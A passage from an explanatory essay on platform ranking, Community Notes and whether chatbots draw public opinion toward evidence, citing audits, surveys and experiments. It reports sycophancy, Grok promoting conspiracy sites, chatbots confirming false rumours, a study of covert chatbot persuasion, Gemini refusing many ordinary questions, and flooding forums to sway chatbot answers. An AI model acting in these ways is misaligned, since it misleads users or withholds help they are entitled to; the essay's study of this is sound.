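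The study counted a post as AI-generated only if a note identified it as such, so it probably missed the most convincing fakes. Image and video generators have improved a great deal since January 2025, so more recent fakes may be more common and more believable. Even so, a platform that demoted only AI-generated posts would have missed about 93% of the misleading posts in these data and would also have demoted accurate posts with AI illustrations.

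### Should a platform rank by estimated truth?

An accuracy ranker would wrongly demote many posts, because most posts are not false. If 5% of posts are false, and the system demotes 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones, then out of 1,000 posts it would demote 40 false ones and 95 true ones. About 70% of the demoted posts would be true.

Yet the same system could greatly strengthen the link between truth and spread. If demotion halves a post's reach, the average false post loses 40% of its reach and the average true post loses 5%. That raises the truth-spread link from 1 to about 1.58, compared with a rough estimate of 1.006 for notes written by volunteers. The demotion figures are invented, but they illustrate how a ranker can be useful overall and still treat many honest authors unfairly. A platform could reduce this unfairness by demoting only posts that good evidence contradicts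 and by letting authors appeal.

That rule still wouldn't cover the first hours of a story. When somebody first posts that the operating theatres have flooded, the claim has no more published support than the insulin story. Slowing both posts until evidence arrives would mean fewer people see the false insulin story before it is corrected, but it would also delay a warning that patients need.

Many posts have no single accuracy score. "The hospital is failing" mixes facts with a judgement about what a hospital should achieve, and a post made entirely of true statements can still mislead. An accuracy term would have to apply only to checkable claims, which would exclude much political argument.

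Such a system would also give its owner power. *Notable links* (2026), commenting on research into X's feed, argues that whoever controls the algorithm has a disproportionate say in how voters see the world. Bias in a learned ranker is harder to find than bias written into the code as a rule. An expert quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that earlier versions of X's code visibly favored Elon Musk's posts, and considers the newer release less transparent than it might seem.

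This is a good reason to distrust a secret accuracy score, but ranking by engagement already gives the platform the same power. Disclosure rules could help. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users specific reasons for restricting a post's visibility, including by demoting it, as Onyx Digital explains. Onyx Digital also found that X's code can demote some government and high-reputation accounts without applying the label that would reveal the demotion.

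Ranking posts by the quality of their sources would avoid having to judge each claim, but it would cover few posts. Only about 10% of the election posts that Li and Gao analysed contained a link, and they could rate the source of just 2.2%. The insulin post has no link, so it couldn't be scored this way.

Another option is to promote posts that people on both sides approve of. One ranker that Stray and colleagues tested used an LLM to predict which political posts both Republicans and Democrats would value. It did not significantly reduce hostility, and people spent less time on X. Relying on cross-camp approval can also leave divisive falsehoods alone, as already seen with notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) reached that conclusion about notes in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, using 1.9 million notes and data on politics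 in 13 countries.

X could demote any post that displays a note. On average, only a quarter of a noted post's lifetime reposts are still to come when the note appears. If the note and demotion together cut those later reposts by 80%, matching Meta's figure for labels and demotion, lifetime reposts would fall by about 20% instead of 12%. Demotion would also give people more reason to organise votes against notes. Columbia Journalism Review found some people doing this on Telegram when a note only added a correction under the post.

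Platforms could instead let users decide how their feeds are ranked. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that uses LLMs to let people rerank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. In September 2026, Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta introduced MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that users can inspect and change (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*). Giving users this choice resolves much of the objection about power, but it changes only the feeds of people who turn the setting on. The people most likely to share the insulin story may be the least likely to choose a feed that hides it.

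## Are private chatbots drawing public opinion toward the evidence?

Popular chatbots seldom endorse conspiracy theories, and people who research politics with one seem to learn about as much as people who search the web. But nobody has shown that chatbots are making public opinion more accurate, partly because most users rarely bring up any particular political subject. There is hardly any evidence on whether people who use chatbots then share more accurate posts.

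### The case for optimism

The philosopher Dan Williams published *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* on 3 March 2026. He argues that social media took influence away from experts and that LLMs "shift influence back towards expert opinion", a line quoted by Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* The argument has four steps:

1. LLMs give answers that mostly reflect evidence and expert consensus.
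2. AI companies have reasons to keep it that way. They sell expertise, so partisan or false answers make the product worse and can also bring lawsuits and bad publicity.
3. People accept expert opinion more readily from an LLM than from an expert, because an LLM can address each person's own doubts without getting tired or talking down to them.
4. People's beliefs therefore move towards expert opinion, and towards each other.

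Williams calls this thesis "highly speculative", according to the news site Hvylya, and says it rests mostly on his own extensive use of LLMs.

He took the idea of convergence from the journalist Dylan Matthews. Matthews's *Pro-social media* divides media into those that make people's pictures of reality diverge, such as the printing press and social media, and those that make them converge. His main example of the second kind is American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts. Matthews thinks LLMs are similar because they answer nearly everyone the same way until a user gives them a lot of context.

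Matthews's evidence is mostly anecdotal. In January 2026, an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good in her car. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, said she had tried to run people over, but when users asked Grok about video of the shooting, its answers contradicted him. Matthews reports that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 gave similar answers.

The debunking experiments support the claim that people will change their minds after talking with a chatbot. They give less support to Williams's explanation, since the same messages worked when participants thought a human had written them. Brady and Finkel point out in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that researchers designed those chatbots to challenge people's views with evidence, which an assistant built to keep people talking would not do.

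### Do companies profit from accuracy?

Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) explains the commercial argument in more detail. A social media company loses nothing when a false post spreads, but an AI company can't sell a law firm a model that misstates case law. Vox argues that it would also be hard to sell a careful model to businesses and a flattering one to everyone else, because adding a bit of irrationality or political bias tends to make a model less useful.

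Brady and Finkel expect advertising to change these incentives. OpenAI put ads in the free version of ChatGPT in February 2026, and within six weeks their annualised revenue exceeded $100 million. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel worry that a company paid for its users' attention will gradually make design choices that keep people chatting, and that people chat longer when the chatbot agrees with them than when it corrects them.

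Both incentives are real, and a company that sells to law firms and also shows ads has both. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a company can get the balance wrong even without ads. Researchers could check whether advertising makes assistants more sycophantic by regularly testing how often the free and paid versions of an assistant agree with users who are mistaken.

### What the survey analysis can show

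Later in March 2026, the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch tried to test the theory with data in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He reports that all the chatbots he examined nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left. This remained true when the chatbots knew the user's politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with claims about rigged elections or vaccines causing autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

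The opinions came from the Cooperative Election Study, a US survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), but no survey respondents talked to a chatbot. In UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch explains that Burn-Murdoch had LLMs play the users and then calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

This formula makes opinions converge automatically. Put opinions on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose a chatbot gives everyone an answer of 5. A user at 9 moves to 8.2, a user at 1 moves to 1.8, and the gap between them shrinks by a fifth. If a sycophantic chatbot instead gives the user at 9 an answer of 7, that user still moves to 8.6. Hardliners move towards the centre whenever the chatbot is less extreme than they are. The weight of 0.2 on the chatbot's answer is an assumption, and Rosen-Birch objects that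 the research Burn-Murdoch cites for it tested chatbots instructed to persuade.

So the analysis is useful evidence about what chatbots tell people, but it can't show how much anyone's opinion changes. Its use of "extreme" also needs some care, because *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, reports after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch that the far-left end of his scale was essentially Barack Obama's position.

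One objection, from the same blog, is that a moderate view is not necessarily the expert view. For example, news organisations that gave climate sceptics equal time for balance made their coverage less accurate. If one person says the hospital has run out of insulin and another says it has plenty, the moderate view is that it is running low, which is false if either of them is right. The part of Burn-Murdoch's results that matters for accuracy is therefore the rejection of conspiracy claims, not the pull towards the centre.

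### How reliable are the answers?

The most detailed audit of chatbots' answers about conspiracy theories, *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026), is already old. Between October and December 2024, the researchers posed as a casually curious user and questioned seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity and two versions of Grok-2 Mini. They asked about five old theories, such as 9/11 being an inside job, and four new ones, such as Democrats having created Hurricane Milton.

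Most of the chatbots usually called the theory a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. They did so slightly more often when the question assumed the theory was true (78%) than when the question was neutral (73%), so at least in these short exchanges they were not simply agreeing with the user. The worst was Grok's "Fun Mode", which joked about whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election and sent people interested in 9/11 to conspiracy websites. X removed the mode's button during the study.

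Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 of roughly 90 questions. A refusal doesn't mislead users, but it doesn't help them either, and they may go to a worse source. The chatbots were also non-committal about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. FitzGerald and colleagues classify such answers as problematic, though they note that real questions remain open.

How well the chatbots handled a theory did not depend only on its age. They rebutted the Hurricane Milton theory, which was only days or weeks old, about as firmly as the old ones, but they were weaker on claims that Trump had faked the attempt on his life or rigged the election. Gemini's refusals explain some of that difference.

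Ordinary breaking news may be harder for chatbots to assess than conspiracy theories, because a false report can sound plausible. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a rumour spread that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, found that the X accounts of Grok and Perplexity both told users it was true, Arab News reported. Full Fact's tests in 2026 found that newer assistants still made major errors about recent images. LLMs therefore seem reliable mainly where experts or journalists have already published an answer.

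Some political questions, such as whom to vote for, have no expert answer. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes an analysis in which all of the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked that question. If many voters took such advice, their votes would converge without anyone becoming better informed.

### Do people learn more from a chatbot than from a search?

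*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) is the most direct test of what people learn from chatbots. Participants in the UK answered questions on several political topics, researched two of them, and then answered the questions again, with two unresearched topics as a comparison. People who used a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who searched the web themselves.

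Whether this is good news depends on what chatbots replace. People who ask a chatbot instead of searching the web end up about as well informed as they would have been, perhaps with less effort, but those who would otherwise have relied on a social media feed, or not looked at all, may learn a good deal. The experiment can't show which case is more common, because participants were told to do research.

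Few people were getting political information from chatbots at the time of Britain's July 2024 general election. In the same paper's survey of 2,499 adults, taken just after the vote, 9% had used a chatbot for political information in the previous four weeks, compared with 36% for social media and 54% for television. Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* cites a figure of 13% for eligible voters who used conversational AI to find information relevant to their vote. Both figures will be out of date, since far more people use chatbots now.

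### Who can change the answers?

An assistant's owner can steer its answers without users knowing. In a Taipei Times article, Marc Faddoul, director of the research group AI Forensics, identifies five places where this can happen. The table gives an example of each, all from Faddoul except the search example. That one comes from *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), which built left-leaning and right-leaning versions of a fact-checking chatbot on GPT-5.1.

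| Where the owner can intervene | What the owner chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model learns from | Musk launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia, in October 2025 to supply training data for Grok |
| Feedback in training | Which answers to reward | Apple changed its training instructions in 2025 to avoid calling Trump's supporters "radical" |
| Web search | Which pages the model can read | Researchers limited searches to news sites on one side of politics |
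| System prompt | The hidden instructions for every conversation | Grok's prompt told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims |
| Filters | Which questions and answers to block | Chinese chatbots block references to the Tiananmen Square massacre |

Grok is the best-documented case of a chatbot's answers changing suddenly. In May 2025, it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised modification. In June, Musk publicly scolded Grok for citing Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. In July, after another update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Faddoul points out that these supposed bugs all seem to match Musk's views.

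Yet Grok was still contradicting Musk about the Minneapolis shooting in January 2026. Vox and Matthews infer from such cases that owners can't easily make a model share their politics. That may be true of a model's overall outlook, because every company trains on much the same text, but its answers on a single subject seem easier to change. One line in Grok's guidelines was enough to bias what it wrote about abortion, and the researchers who built the partisan fact-checkers needed only a list of permitted news sites and a different system prompt. Such small changes would leave a model just as good at unrelated work, such as case law.

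Outsiders can also influence answers by publishing material for chatbots to find. Vox reports that people are filling online forums with plugs for products to trick chatbots into recommending them. The same method could promote a false claim, and it should work best on subjects with few other pages. A dozen invented posts about one hospital's insulin might be most of what a chatbot finds in the first hour, while the reliable pages about 9/11 would be hard to outnumber.

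Chatbots could make this problem worse by taking readers and revenue from the news organisations whose reporting they depend on. If the local paper closes, there may be no reporter to phone the hospital's pharmacy and no accurate report to compete with the invented posts.

### How far can a biased assistant move people?

Even a heavily biased assistant seems to have little effect on people who don't raise the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use a chatbot service they had built on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the argument fit naturally into the conversation,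 such as after a question about jobs or the economy.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unbiased chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their views. That conversation changed their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have changed about 1% of votes, a result that could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation would have changed about 21%.

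The main reason seems to be lack of opportunity. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the biased chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the service, which raised the share to 60% by the end. People with the biased chatbot averaged only two or three conversations in which it mentioned basic income over the eight weeks, although the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

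This is reassuring for anyone worried about owners like Musk, but it is a problem for Williams's argument. An accurate chatbot, like a biased one, can only influence beliefs that come up in conversation. If somebody believes the insulin story and asks only for recipes and help with emails, the chatbot will never correct it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits.

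Hidden bias has more effect when people do ask. Earlier in the study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about half the immediate effect of the open argument about basic income, though the subjects were different. A chatbot's owner who wanted to influence people would therefore do better to bias answers on subjects they already ask about than to bring up new ones.

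The experiment also covered only one policy, and the facts don't settle who is right about it. A chatbot that is accurate about everything could correct a user about vaccines one month and a crime rate the next. These effects might each be too small to detect in a survey on one subject but together leave users better informed. No experiment has tested this yet.

### What if the experts are wrong?

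When people converge on expert opinion, they adopt the experts' mistakes too. Matthews admits that this happened with network television. In 1961, CBS pushed out the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the American South. From Arse to Elbow argues that some of today's fringe opinions will turn out to be right, and that chatbots will marginalise them along with the wrong ones.

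Suppose 70% of people judge each of 100 disputed claims correctly, and then everyone adopts the answers of a chatbot that gets 95 of them right. Average accuracy would rise from 70% to 95%, but on the other five claims, the share of people who are right would fall from 70% to zero. With nobody left to argue against those errors, people would share them and reject the corrections, so the truth-spread link for those claims would fall below 1.

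Williams accepts that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that LLMs "might reduce epistemic diversity in broader society" (quoted in Hvylya). But he argues that critics should compare LLMs with the sources people actually use. He expects LLMs to be "much more reliable" than most of those sources, even allowing for sycophancy (quoted in From Arse to Elbow).

Williams is probably right about average accuracy, at least for subjects that experts have studied, though his reply doesn't address the five claims on which everybody is wrong together. But people don't adopt every answer a chatbot gives, and the weak effects that Velez and colleagues found make both a large loss of diversity and a large gain in accuracy unlikely for now. If chatbots become much more influential, it will matter more that their answers include serious disagreements among experts and how sure the experts are.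 A non-committal answer about the Kennedy assassination could then be a strength, as long as the chatbot didn't treat the 9/11 theories the same way.

### From a private answer to a public post

Williams's argument is about what people believe. A private answer affects what spreads only if a user asks about a claim before sharing it, gets a correct answer, accepts it and then changes what they post. Nobody else sees the answer unless the user passes it on.

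No study seems to have followed ordinary users of AI assistants to see whether the claims they share are more accurate than those other people share. The closest studies measured intentions to share, with mixed results. Debunking chatbots made people less willing to share conspiracy theories, but people who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were more willing to share both true and false headlines.

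The people who post most may also be the hardest to reach. Burn-Murdoch found that the radical left, the radical right and believers in conspiracy theories are over-represented among people who post on social media. A chatbot could inform the average voter better and still have little effect on feeds, because the average voter writes few of the posts.

Still, a few people asking a chatbot before they share a post could make some difference. If 1% of the people who see the insulin story ask first, and the answer halves their chance of sharing it, its expected cascade shrinks from 10 people to about 9.6, as with the debunking conversations. A chatbot can also confirm true posts. If 1% of the people who see the flood story ask first, and the answer raises their chance of sharing it by half, its expected cascade grows from 10 people to about 10.5. Together, these changes give a truth-spread link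 of 1.09. If R starts at 0.46 instead of 0.9, the link is only about 1.01.

Those figures are based on the assumptions that the chatbot is right, which is least likely in the first hours of a story, and that people careful enough to ask it are as likely to share a claim as everyone else.

An experiment like that of Velez and colleagues could test these guesses. Researchers could give a random half of participants an assistant that looks up any post they paste into it, give the rest an ordinary search engine, and compare what the two groups share from their public accounts. Most people rarely share false news, so the study would need far more than 3,160 participants. A company such as Meta, which has both an assistant and several social networks, could run it much more easily than a university.
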